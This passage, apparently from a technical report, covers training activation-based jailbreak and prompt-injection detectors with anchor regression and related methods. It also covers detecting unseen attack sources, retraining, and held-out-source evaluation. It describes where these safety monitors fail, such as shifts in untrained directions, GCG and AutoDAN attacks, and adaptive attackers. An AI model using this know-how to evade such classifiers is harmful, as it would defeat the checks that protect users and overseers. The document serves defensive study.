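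| Penalty strength | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts detected after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 12.3% | 69.6% |
| γ = 2 | 13.0% | 76.2% |
| γ = 5 | 16.1% | 83.4% |
| γ → ∞ | 23.6% | 90.0% |

At γ = 5, the 1.7-point loss of accuracy becomes a 3.8-point rise in the false-alarm rate. Suppose a service handles a million prompts a day, of which 1% are harmful. Raising γ from 1 to 5 flags about 38,000 more benign prompts a day. If every attacker has adopted the plain format, the service catches about 1,400 more harmful prompts a day, with 27 extra false alarms for each. If only a tenth have, it catches 140 more, with about 270 extra false alarms for each. Raising γ only to 2 adds about 10 false alarms for each additional catch if every attacker has switched.

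This probe is too inaccurate to deploy, and a better one would give different numbers, but the same calculation works for any classifier. A developer can compute the first column of the table from held-out prompts, but needs an assumed or observed shift to compute the second.

### Setting γ from the expected shift

For a linear model, the theorem relates γ directly to the size of the shifts the developer expects. If new sources are expected to move the data up to twice as far from the average as the training sources typically did, γ should be 4, and if up to three times as far, 9. Kania and Wit also say that developers would ideally choose γ by knowing the largest future shift.

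To inform the forecast, a developer can arrange past sources by date, train on the earlier ones and record the mean residual on the next source to appear. If that residual is three times the typical mean residual on fresh prompts from the earlier sources, covering the new source would have required a γ of at least 9. This is only a lower bound, because a large shift can have little effect on one particular classifier's residual, and no γ covers a shift in a new direction.

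The developer may also know which way the sources will move. Oberst and colleagues developed targeted anchor regression, in which the user specifies the set of anchor values to guard against. The ordinary method centres this set on the training average, but the targeted version does not have to. In the two-feature probe, a developer might expect plainer formats but not more elaborate ones. If the source term were certain to be −2 for all prompts, adding a constant to the score would cancel the shift, and the probe could keep using format without losing accuracy. The penalty is useful to the extent that the size or sign of the shift is uncertain.

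A value of γ derived from shift sizes alone may be far from the best one for a probe with a strong ridge penalty, because γ interacts with ordinary regularisation.

### The quantile reading

The Gaussian result mentioned earlier gives a way to choose γ without a causal model. Given the source, the expected squared error is the sum of the variance within the source, which is constant, and the squared mean residual, which varies between sources. If the data are jointly normal, the mean residual is normal with mean zero, so its square equals the average of that square multiplied by a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Replacing the chi-squared variable with one of its percentiles gives the anchor loss, with γ equal to that percentile.

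| Percentile of the error across anchor values | 50th | 68th | 90th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.71 | 3.84 | 6.63 |

Under these assumptions, ordinary least squares minimises the 68th percentile of the error.

The percentile interpretation of γ fails when there are only a few sources. In the two-feature probe, the two sources always have the same squared error, so every percentile equals the average and the best γ is 1 for any percentile. Even with many groups, the formula only roughly predicts the best γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather over two years, with each day as a separate anchor level. For the 90th percentile, the best γ was about 2, while the formula gives 2.71, and it reduced that percentile of the error by about 10% compared with least squares. For the 5th percentile, the best γ was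 about 0.35, while the formula gives 0.004.

They therefore advise against reading γ off the formula. They recommend choosing a percentile, splitting the data so that no anchor level appears in both training and test parts, and taking the γ that minimises that percentile on the test part. This works with hundreds of days as anchor levels, but with twelve attack sources the 90th percentile depends on one or two of them.

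### Leave-one-source-out validation

A developer with few sources can hold out each one in turn, train on the others at several values of γ, and choose the value with the lowest average error on the held-out sources. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) recommends a similar procedure for a different method of learning stable predictors. If separate validation environments are available, it recommends choosing the penalty with the smallest worst-case error among them instead. Kania and Wit note that cross-validation for anchor regression was proposed without a proof that it works, though they prove that it works for their own method.

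Ordinary cross-validation is unsuitable because it splits the prompts at random. Every source then appears in both parts, so the test part resembles the training mixture, on which γ = 1 is best apart from sampling noise. Berarducci and colleagues do use folds from the same two environments, but they minimise a measure of instability between the environments and ignore the average error. With unlimited data, this criterion would always select the largest penalty. The values it selected in their two examples, 9.2 and 1.9, were finite because the estimates were noisy. An analogous rule for attack sources would choose the γ with the smallest mean residuals on fresh prompts. This would show how much penalty the data can support, but not how much is worth the lost accuracy.

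Leave-one-source-out validation is also biased towards small γ. Suppose that k sources are random draws from one population and all move the data along one direction. In expectation, the squared distance between the held-out source and the average of the others is k/(k − 2) times the average squared spread of those others. The best γ for held-out error is therefore roughly k/(k − 2), which is 1.5 for six sources and 1.2 for twelve. This γ is right for new sources similar to the old ones, but the procedure cannot show whether future attacks will move the data further.

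Choosing γ to minimise the worst error over held-out sources would let the source with the noisiest labels dominate the choice, as it can in GroupDRO. The developer can instead compute, for each held-out source, the change in error from γ = 1 to the candidate value, and look at the worst and best changes. The part of the error that no classifier can remove cancels out of this difference. Londschien notes, however, that if the features are noisier in some sources, the residual variance depends on the classifier, so subtracting the error of a fixed reference does not remove it.

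### The intensive-care study

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* is the largest test of anchor regression so far. It used about 10 million observations from 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. The study fitted linear models and boosted trees, each with 100 to 200 features, to predict two blood measurements (creatinine after 24 hours and lactate after 4 hours) and two emergencies (acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within 8 hours).

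The study used six core databases. To test on one of them, it trained on the other five. It set aside three more in advance because they were especially unlike the rest, and used them only for testing in the main comparison. One covers children at a Chinese hospital, one covers patients with a suspected infection at another, and the third, from the Chicago area, has sparser measurements. The anchor was the name of the database.

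For creatinine, boosted trees with γ above 1 reduced the squared error by around 1% on four of the test databases and by around 3% on the children's hospital. Linear models improved by around 1 to 3% on three databases, two of them from the especially dissimilar group. For kidney injury, a measure of how well the model ranks rare events improved by about 1% on some databases and by about 4% on the children's hospital. The method achieved these gains at favourable values of γ. By the study's own account the results were not uniformly positive, although earlier work on intensive-care data had found that many competing methods barely improved on simple baselines.

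Because a gain of 1% sounds negligible, the study also measured performance as the number of patients from the new hospital that a locally trained model would need to match the imported one. The anchor penalty roughly doubled that number for trees on one Boston database and for linear models on three others. By this measure too, the study found that the penalty helped most on the most dissimilar databases, where a local model needed the fewest patients to match the imported one. The children's hospital is a partial exception. It had the largest improvement in squared error, but a local model needed fewer than 100 patients to match even the penalised imported model.

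#### How validation chose γ

The study selected γ by leaving out one training database at a time and minimising the average error. This typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which suited the core databases but was too small for the three dissimilar ones. This fits the bias described above, because the core databases resemble one another and holding one out simulates only a modest shift.

The validated γ is therefore better treated as a minimum when future attacks are likely to differ from past sources more than those sources differ from one another. The developer can use the false-alarm table to set the maximum. In the two-feature probe, a developer who can tolerate two more false alarms per 100 benign prompts, at 90% detection, could raise γ to about 3. If even the validated γ causes too many false alarms, the developer needs better features or more data, because no γ will give both the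 required robustness and an acceptable false-alarm rate.

#### Comparing anchors

For the lactate task, the study compared four anchors:

- the name of the database
- the database combined with admission type, insurance, ward and year
- the diagnosis codes
- the identity of the patient, each of whom contributes many observations

With each of them, at least one value of γ above 1 improved the linear models on the Salzburg, Chicago and children's databases. The pattern for the trees was similar but noisier.

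The diagnosis codes are the most informative case because they violate exogeneity but still helped, which suggests that the method tolerates some violations in practice. This is encouraging for attack sources whose history makes their exogeneity doubtful. But if four very different anchors all help on the same databases, the penalty may work partly by restraining the model in general, and less through the specific shifts that each anchor records. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and it does not show that an arbitrary grouping of prompts would work.

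#### When labelled examples of the new source arrive

The study also measured what happens once some patients from the new hospital become available. For linear models, it refitted the coefficients b by minimising

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀb)² + α‖b − b_source‖²

over the new patients, where b_source holds the anchor regression coefficients from the old hospitals and α sets how strongly the fit stays near them. It chose γ and α together by cross-validation on the new patients, which removes the need to guess the size of the shift.

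With very few new patients, the imported model did best unchanged. With more, refitting it did best, and with many, a model trained only on local data did best. For most core databases, the imported data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. For the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 when predicting lactate or creatinine. If attacks behave similarly, a large γ matters most in the first days of a new attack style. After that, the team may gain more from collecting a modest set of labelled examples than from any penalty.

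### Protecting against rare, large shifts

Raising γ increases protection by the same proportion in every direction in which the sources differ. This is wasteful if most sources shift a little and a rare one shifts a lot. In the earlier example from Londschien, ordinary anchor regression needs a γ of at least 10 to cover the rare shifts.

Londschien's alternative, CVaR anchor regression, borrows a measure of risk from finance. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of a quantity over its worst fraction α. The new loss applies it to the squared mean residuals:

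Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μₑ(b)²).

As before, wₑ is the share of source e, σₑ² is the variance of its residuals and μₑ is their mean. At α = 1, the average includes all the data and the method is ordinary anchor regression. At α = 0.1, the penalty includes only the tenth of the data from the sources with the largest squared mean residuals. When α is at most the share of the smallest source, the penalty is the largest squared mean residual, and every training shift is covered at γ = 1.

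In the example, the features and the target follow

X = δₑ + H + ε_X, Y = H₁ + H₂ + ε_Y,

with two features, two hidden confounders and independent noise. The shift δₑ is ±(1, 0) in the common sources, which supply 90% of the data, and ±(0, 3) in the rare ones. The noise in Y has variance 2 in the common sources and 1 in the rare ones. The mean residuals have size |b₁| in the common sources and 3|b₂| in the rare ones, and solving for the coefficients gives the following errors.

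| Method | b₁ | b₂ | Squared error, common sources | Squared error, rare sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The average squared shift is the same along both axes, so ordinary anchor regression cannot distinguish the frequent small shift from the rare large one and shrinks both coefficients equally. CVaR anchor regression mainly shrinks the coefficient of the feature with the rare large shift and keeps more of the other. Its error is lower than that of ordinary anchor regression with γ = 10 on both common and rare sources. Compared with γ = 4, its error is the same on common sources and lower on rare ones.

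For a linear model the loss remains convex. One can minimise it over the coefficients and an extra number t, which marks the cutoff for the worst fraction:

Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ {t + (1/α) Σₑ wₑ max(μₑ(b)² − t, 0)}.

The bias from small sources is more serious here than in ordinary anchor regression, because the worst fraction may consist of small sources that have not really shifted. A safety dataset with a rare attack style needs more examples of that style before a low α makes sense.

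The method also brings no benefit if the shifts follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal. CVaR then only rescales γ, by a factor of about 4.4 at α = 0.1, and the estimates can be noisier for the same effective penalty. In Londschien's simulations with non-elliptical shifts or a misspecified model, lower values of α reduced the error once the sample reached about 1,000 observations. In one example, they could increase the error in smaller samples.

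Londschien also tested the method on New York taxi fares, with pickup zones as the anchor. The models trained on six million trips from July 2019 and predicted fares in April 2020, during the pandemic. For linear models, boosted trees and a neural network, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones, weighted by trips, while keeping the overall error similar. Fares are a numerical target, and the zones had far more data than most attack sources, so estimates from a dozen sources of a few hundred prompts each should be less precise.

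## Attacks that shift the data in directions absent from training

The worst-case guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the training sources differ. If an attack moves the activations in another direction, a classifier trained with the penalty can be more vulnerable to that shift than one fitted by ordinary least squares.

### Counting the directions

The penalty uses only each source's average activations and average label, so each source counts as a single point. Two points lie on a line and three lie on a plane, so K sources can differ in at most K − 1 independent directions. For the 17 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie*, that is at most 16. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations at each layer, so the penalty would include no information about at least 4,080 directions. If an attack shifted the activations in a random direction, on average only 0.4% of the shift's squared length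 would lie within the 16 known directions.

Real attacks probably overlap more than that, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others and many attacks share wording. A developer can measure the overlap by subtracting the overall training average from a new source's average activations and computing what share of the difference's squared length lies within the known directions. Sampling error makes the overlap look too small, because nearly all the squared length it adds is outside those directions. With 400 prompts and features of variance 1, it adds about 10. The developer can remove this bias by splitting the prompts in half and multiplying the two halves' averages coordinate by coordinate, instead of squaring one average.

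### How the penalty can increase exposure

The two-feature probe used earlier to measure the cost in accuracy has a content feature S = Y + ε_S and a format feature F = A + Y + ε_F. Now add a third feature,

G = Y + ε_G,

for example the amount of technical vocabulary. G is higher in harmful prompts, and no training source moves it. With weights s, f and g, the anchor loss is

(1 − s − f − g)² + s² + f² + g² + γf².

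Setting the derivatives to zero gives

s = g = (1 + γ)/(4 + 3γ), f = 1/(4 + 3γ).

As γ rises, the weight on format falls towards zero and the weight on G, written g, rises from 2/7 at γ = 1 to 1/3 in the limit. A shift of size t in G adds g²t² to the squared error, so the added error grows by up to 36% from its value at γ = 1. The table gives the squared error on familiar data, after the source term in F moves to −2 for all prompts, and after G falls by 2 for all prompts.

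| Penalty strength | Weight on F | Weight on G | Familiar data | Format shift | Shift in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.286 | 0.347 | 0.612 |
| γ = 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.290 | 0.320 | 0.650 |
| γ = 5 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.305 | 0.313 | 0.704 |
| γ → ∞ | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.778 |

Detection rates follow the same pattern. If only harmful prompts shift and the threshold stays at zero, raising γ from 1 to 5 increases detection from 84.1% to 90.1% after the format shift, but lowers it from 62.4% to 54.6% after the shift in G.

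The penalty reduces the probe's weight on F, and the probe compensates by relying more on S and G. In the training data, S and G have exactly the same relation to the label and to the sources. S might stay reliable under every future attack while G fails under the next one, and no method could distinguish S from G using these data.

The penalty can also reduce exposure. If G contained no information about harm and the probe used it only to cancel noise in F, the weight on G would shrink along with the weight on F. To see which effect dominates in a real probe, a developer can split the coefficient vector into parts inside and outside the known directions, then track the length of the outside part as γ rises.

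### The best achievable error

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* derives the best protection that any linear predictor can offer when future shifts may include new directions. In its model, the data from source e follow

X = δₑ + η, Y = βᵀX + ξ.

Here δₑ is the source's shift, β is the vector of the features' effects on the label, and η and ξ are noise terms that may be correlated because of hidden confounders. Unlike anchor regression, this model excludes shifts that act directly on the label or the confounders.

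This restriction makes part of β recoverable. If a source moves the average features by μₑ, it moves the average label by βᵀμₑ, so comparing sources reveals β along the directions in which they differ. The data leave the rest of β open. To see why, take any vector α at right angles to all the training shifts. Since αᵀδₑ = 0, the second equation can also take the form

Y = (β + α)ᵀX + (ξ − αᵀη).

The new noise term has the same distribution in every source, so β and β + α fit the training data equally well. But when a new attack shifts the features by v, their predictions of the average label differ by αᵀv. For prompts, we therefore cannot tell from the training data whether an unfamiliar kind of wording makes requests more harmful or only makes them look different.

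A bound on the error therefore requires an assumption about β. The paper assumes that its length is at most C, a number that the user chooses. Let C_ker be the greatest length that the undetermined part of β can then have, let R be a matrix whose columns are the new directions, and let γ′ be the largest squared size of a shift in those directions. The worst-case error of a predictor b is

anchor loss + γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)².

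The length ‖Rᵀb‖ measures how much the predictor relies on the new directions. In the worst case, each unit of shift moves the label by C_ker and the prediction by ‖Rᵀb‖ in the opposite direction, so the two lengths add.

The second term is at least γ′C_ker² for every b, so the best achievable error grows linearly with γ′. For shifts in known directions, it levels off as γ grows. The best predictor uses the new directions less as γ′ grows, and stops using them once γ′ passes a threshold. Anchor regression comes close to the best achievable error when the new shifts are tiny. Above the threshold, its error is higher than the best achievable for every γ, unless it puts no weight on the new directions.

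### Deciding which directions to distrust

To apply this advice to the three-feature probe, suppose that G might shift by up to 2 and the developer is sure that such a shift would leave the labels unchanged. Then C_ker is 0 and γ′ is 4. At γ = 5, the extra term lowers the weight on G from 0.32 to 0.08. The squared error on familiar data rises from 0.305 to 0.374, but the error after a shift in G falls from 0.704 to 0.403. If the developer were less sure about the labels and set C_ker to 0.5, the best weight on G would be exactly zero once γ′ exceeded 0.92.

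The example works because the developer singled out G. The content feature S is also untested, and a developer who completely distrusted both G and S would have to rely on format alone. The error at γ = 5 would then be 0.78 on familiar data, compared with 1.00 for a probe that scores every prompt zero. In a probe with 4,096 features and 17 sources, distrusting every untested direction would leave only the 16 directions in which the sources differ most clearly, and these are likely to reflect style more than harm.

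The developer therefore needs outside information about which directions an attacker can move in. According to *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, unlabelled inputs from the new conditions are enough to bound the shift. A red team could supply these inputs by trying unfamiliar techniques. The developer can then add the extra term for the directions in which the inputs shifted, or remove those directions from the probe's input. The paper also suggests using its worst-case calculation to choose which new conditions to collect data from.

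### A test on gene-expression data

The paper tested the theory on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The dataset contains 162,751 cells and 622 genes, and in some cells experimenters had suppressed one gene. The task was to predict the activity of each of 28 target genes from the three genes most strongly related to it. Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. The test sets contained only cells with a suppressed gene. In 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of these cells, the suppressed gene was one of the other two predictor genes, whose shifts were absent from training.

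In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, anchor regression and distributional robustness via invariant gradients had the lowest errors when the test cells had only the familiar shift. Once a third of the cells had new shifts, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and their errors rose markedly with the strength of the shift. The paper's own method, which includes the extra term, had a fairly stable error, and its lead grew with the proportion of new shifts. The paper plots errors averaged over all 28 targets and three training sets per target, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

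Anchor regression used γ = 50, which was modest for these data because the suppressed cells made up only 0.2% of each training set. If the fit weights sources by size, covering the cells' full shift would take a γ of more than 500. An extreme penalty therefore does not explain why anchor regression did worse than least squares. The test was very different from classifying prompts, since it had three features, a numerical target and one observed shift. It also let the paper's method guard against shifts in every new direction, which was workable with three features but would not be with 4,096.

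### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

The shortage of directions matters less if new attacks mostly combine old tactics, for example by putting a known encoding inside a known kind of role-play. The resulting shifts might then be combinations of familiar ones.

Even in the most favourable case, a new combination of tactics needs a larger γ than its parts. Suppose that plain, role-play and encoded prompts each make up a third of the training data, and that the effects of role-play and encoding on the activations add up. A γ of 2 then covers the shift of each training source, but covering prompts that use both tactics takes a γ of 8. This is four times as large because the combination lies twice as far from the training average as plain prompts do, on the opposite side.

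The effects of combined tactics may not be additive, though. A language model computes its activations through many nonlinear steps, so encoded dialogue in a story may produce a pattern that neither stories nor encoding produces alone. Two attacks described by the same tactics can still shift the average activations in different directions. Therefore, even if a dictionary of tactics describes new attacks well, that is not evidence that the anchor penalty covers them.

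A developer with crossed data can check whether the effects of two tactics, such as role-play and encoding, add up. The developer takes the average activations of prompts with both tactics, subtracts the averages for role-play alone and encoding alone, and adds the average for plain text. If the effects add up, the result is zero apart from sampling error. If it is clearly not zero, the combination has a component of its own, which may point in a new direction. Ten tactics form 45 pairs, so these components could outnumber the directions of the single tactics. Training prompts that combine several tactics, as those in WildJailbreak do, can reveal such components if the anchor has indicators for the pairs.

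Attacks collected over time provide some evidence that attacks can change gradually. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, and its confidence declined slowly. However, about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 templates, sampled according to their popularity on a website, so some of the continuity comes from the dataset's design. The dataset also leaves out attacks spread over several messages and those written for a single request.

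In the same study, Piet and colleagues also tested a much sharper change. They ran a regularly retrained version of their detector on two automated attacks that were absent from its training data, GCG, which appends an optimised string to a request, and AutoDAN, which generates adversarial text. Among the prompts that drew a harmful response, the detector caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks. A detector may thus cope with new human-written templates because they resemble old ones, yet miss attacks generated in a new way. These results only indirectly test whether the anchor penalty would cover such shifts, because the detector was fully fine-tuned and the researchers did not measure directions in a fixed set of activations.

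Nor do attackers who adapt to a classifier have any reason to stay within the covered shifts.

### Detecting a stream from an unseen source

Since no training method can rule out new directions, a developer also needs a way to notice them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* tests whether a series of attack prompts comes from any known source, where a source is an attack method applied to a particular model. Its main detector, Persist-3, works as follows:

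1. Take the target model's internal representation of each prompt and reduce it to at most 32 dimensions, the ones in which the known attacks vary most.
2. Measure how far the prompt is from the centre of each known source, allowing for the source's spread.
3. Convert each distance into a p-value, which is roughly the share of held-out prompts from that source that are at least as far from its centre.
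4. For each source, average the negative logarithm of the p-values over the last ten prompts, so that a high average means a poor match.
5. Raise an alarm if even the best-matching source has an average above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Each decision depends on only the last 12 prompts. A second detector accumulates evidence over the whole series, which helps it detect weak but persistent differences.

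The study used eleven attack sources and four language models and left out one source at a time, for 330 configurations. Each test series had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unseen source halfway through. The thresholds came from known sources only. Persist-3 detected the unseen source in 45.8% of series (95% interval 33.5% to 62.7%), and the cumulative detector did so in 64.8% (49.0% to 79.3%). The intervals are wide because only eleven sources were available. Neither detector raised a false alarm in 1,835 series that each came from a single known source. When a series switched between two known sources, they raised alarms in 0.6% and 0.3% of series, respectively.

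Across the eleven sources, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance from the nearest known source, so the attacks the detector misses are mostly those that resemble a known attack in the 32 dimensions. The anchor penalty may protect against some of them, but similarity in 32 dimensions does not guarantee it. The detector cannot register a change confined to the discarded dimensions, though a probe that uses all 4,096 activations may still respond to it. A developer could add the probe's score as an extra dimension, so that the detector can detect any shift that changes the distribution of scores.

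After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the series to a stricter review. In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B, this led the system to escalate 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points more of the originally successful attacks.

| Existing defence | Alone | With Persist-3 | With the cumulative detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK: successful attacks escalated | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| MTK: extra prompts escalated | – | 8.0% | 10.9% |
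| Prompt Guard 2: successful attacks escalated | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2: extra prompts escalated | – | 12.1% | 16.1% |

Every 100 extra escalations caught between five and eight more successful attacks. These figures assume that the stricter review stops every attack it receives.

The test series contained only attacks, whereas real traffic is mostly benign and mixes many users. A service would have to separate likely attacks first or track each account separately, but many attackers may send fewer than 12 prompts. Detection also became less reliable when prompts from known sources appeared among those from the new source.

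### Retraining over time

When the data shifts gradually, the simplest remedy is to keep retraining the detector. Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one month of human-labelled prompts. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the next version trained on all the labels collected so far. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of benign prompts, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining with human labels.

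Self-labelling depends on the initial human labels. When these covered only the first week and the threshold allowed 0.3% false alarms, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for one retrained on human labels. Retraining the self-trained detector monthly instead of weekly lowered its detection rate to 95.6%, about the same as not retraining at all.

Piet and colleagues had less favourable results with the classifier closest to a probe, for which they trained only a small final layer (a classification head) on top of a frozen Llama model. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this classifier caught 96.4% of jailbreaks without retraining, 95.6% with weekly self-labelling and 99.9% with weekly human labels. The first two figures come from single runs, so the small decline may be chance, but self-labelling clearly did not help as human labels did. One likely reason is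 that when a detector labels a new attack as benign, its successor is trained on that mistake. A developer who relies on a probe should therefore plan for some human labelling.

To find attacks that the detector misses, Piet and colleagues developed active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks. When a response appears harmful, a language model separates the prompt's harmful request from the text around it. The system then inserts ten other harmful requests into the same text and checks the answers. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the text as a jailbreak.

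Active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks that drew a harmful response, far more than the retrained detector. It flagged 1% of benign prompts. It cannot block an attack before the model responds, and it misses jailbreaks that work for only one request. It is mainly useful for finding examples of a new attack for people to label.

Those examples can become a new anchor source, which adds the new attack's direction to those the anchors cover. The source will be small at first and contain only harmful prompts, so before refitting the probe the developer should add more prompts in the same style, including benign ones, and give the source the same weight as the others.

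## Testing on attack sources held out of training

In a held-out-source test, a developer trains a classifier on every attack source but one, then measures its errors on the source left out. This is the closest the developer can come, using past data, to testing on a new attack. Several research groups have run such tests on probes, but none used an anchor penalty. Their results show how much accuracy a better training method could recover and how a careless test can mislead.

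### How far accuracy falls on a new dataset

For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity compiled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions planted in emails or tool outputs. After Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, six datasets were entirely malicious, five were entirely benign and six contained both kinds of prompt.

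Fomin trained logistic-regression probes on the activations of four language models and evaluated them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the cross-validated AUC, Fomin split the prompts at random into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four, so nearly every dataset contributed to both training and testing. For the held-out AUC, Fomin scored each dataset with a probe trained only on the other datasets.

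On Llama-3.1-8B, the cross-validated AUC was 0.996 and the held-out AUC was 0.912, a gap of 0.084. The gap was 0.080 for Gemma-3-27B, and 0.154 and 0.165 for two small Qwen models. Results for individual datasets varied much more. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, which plants instructions in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the direct harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent prompts.

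Other groups have found similar gaps. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested probes on seven safety benchmarks and nine language models. The best single-layer probe averaged an AUC of 0.941 on familiar benchmarks and 0.842 on held-out ones. They kept variants of the same prompt on the same side of each split, so near-copies cannot explain the higher figure. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets.

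David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow*. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, a linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in cross-validation. On seven held-out datasets that contained both benign and malicious prompts, it caught an average of 38.9%, with results ranging from 0.5% to 93.5%.

Part of a gap in pooled AUC can come from the pooling itself. Fomin ranked all the held-out scores together, although they came from different probes, whose scores may be on different scales. In David and colleagues' 29-dataset test, one neural-network probe had an average AUC of 0.844 within datasets but 0.747 on its pooled scores.

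Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe a further bias. Leaving out harmful examples lowers their share of the training data, so the model tends to give the left-out examples lower scores. On random data, where the true AUC is 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 when they left out one example at a time. In Fomin's data, leaving out a malicious dataset of 10,000 prompts would lower the malicious share from 47% to about 41%, and leaving out a benign one of that size would raise it to about 52%. But Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight when training the probes, so this bias probably explains little of the gap.

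Holding out one dataset can also make the test too easy if a similar dataset stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain direct harmful requests. Fomin measured 71.1% accuracy on the two together when holding out each one separately, but only 44.6% when holding out both at once.

### Seven attempted remedies

Fomin then tried seven ways to improve held-out accuracy, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama probe's starting accuracy was 81.8%.

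| Remedy | What it does | Change in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Discourages representations that let a second network name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes 16 directions that identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Reweighting by size | Weights prompts by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Milder reweighting | Weights prompts by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
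| Category reweighting | Balances the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign prompts, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Shortcut removal | Sets 22 dataset-dependent features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these changes is nearly as large as the accuracy lost on new datasets, which reached 25 points on one of them. Class balancing was unlikely to help because the original probe already balanced the classes. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, and found no setting of adversarial training that both improved accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds.

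None of the seven was an anchor penalty. Simply adding one to Fomin's experiment would not be a fair test, because so many of the datasets contain only one class that the penalty would partly reward the probe for recognising the dataset.

The datasets are easy to recognise. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many rarely active features, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. This accuracy does not prove that the harm classifier relies on dataset identity. Among the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, Fomin found 14 whose weight at least halved, or changed sign, when some dataset was left out of training. Deleting all features of this kind changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features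 could replace them, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

### A warning about very large penalties

Subspace projection is the remedy most relevant to anchor regression. Fomin trained a classifier to predict which dataset an example came from, then removed the 16 directions in activation space most heavily weighted by that classifier before training the harm classifier. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of emails with planted instructions, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed average accuracy by 0.02 points. The 16 dataset directions accounted for 9.2% of the squared length of the harm classifier's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

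Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that indicate harm. Some overlap is unavoidable because so many of the datasets contain only one class, and the experiment cannot show how much would remain if every dataset contained both classes.

With crossed data, however, a very large γ has a similar effect to projection. Let mₑ be the average features of source e, measured from the overall average. If every source has the same share of harmful prompts, its average label equals the overall average, so the mean residual is −mₑᵀb and the anchor loss becomes

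Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ (mₑᵀb)².

As γ grows, the minimising weights approach mₑᵀb = 0 for every source. The weight vector is then at right angles to every difference between source averages. A developer would get the same classifier by removing those directions from the features and running least squares on the rest. The averages of 17 sources normally differ in 16 directions, the same number that Fomin removed.

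Fomin's result is therefore a reason for caution about large penalties, but Fomin did not test them. Fomin removed directions taken from a classifier's weights, which are generally not the same as the differences between source averages. Fomin's labels were also unbalanced, and in single-class data a large γ can increase the probe's use of the directions that projection removes. With crossed data, a moderate γ reduces the probe's use of those directions without ending it, so its effect is milder than that of projection.

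Before tuning, a developer with crossed data can check the extreme case by removing the differences between source averages and measuring accuracy on each held-out source. If accuracy on some sources falls by tens of points, as it did on InjecAgent, very large values of γ are unsafe even when average accuracy looks acceptable.

### What AUC hides

AUC covers every threshold, including many that flag too many benign prompts to be usable. If every prompt from one attack scores higher than 92% of benign prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts is higher than all of the attack's scores, so the classifier misses every prompt from that attack.

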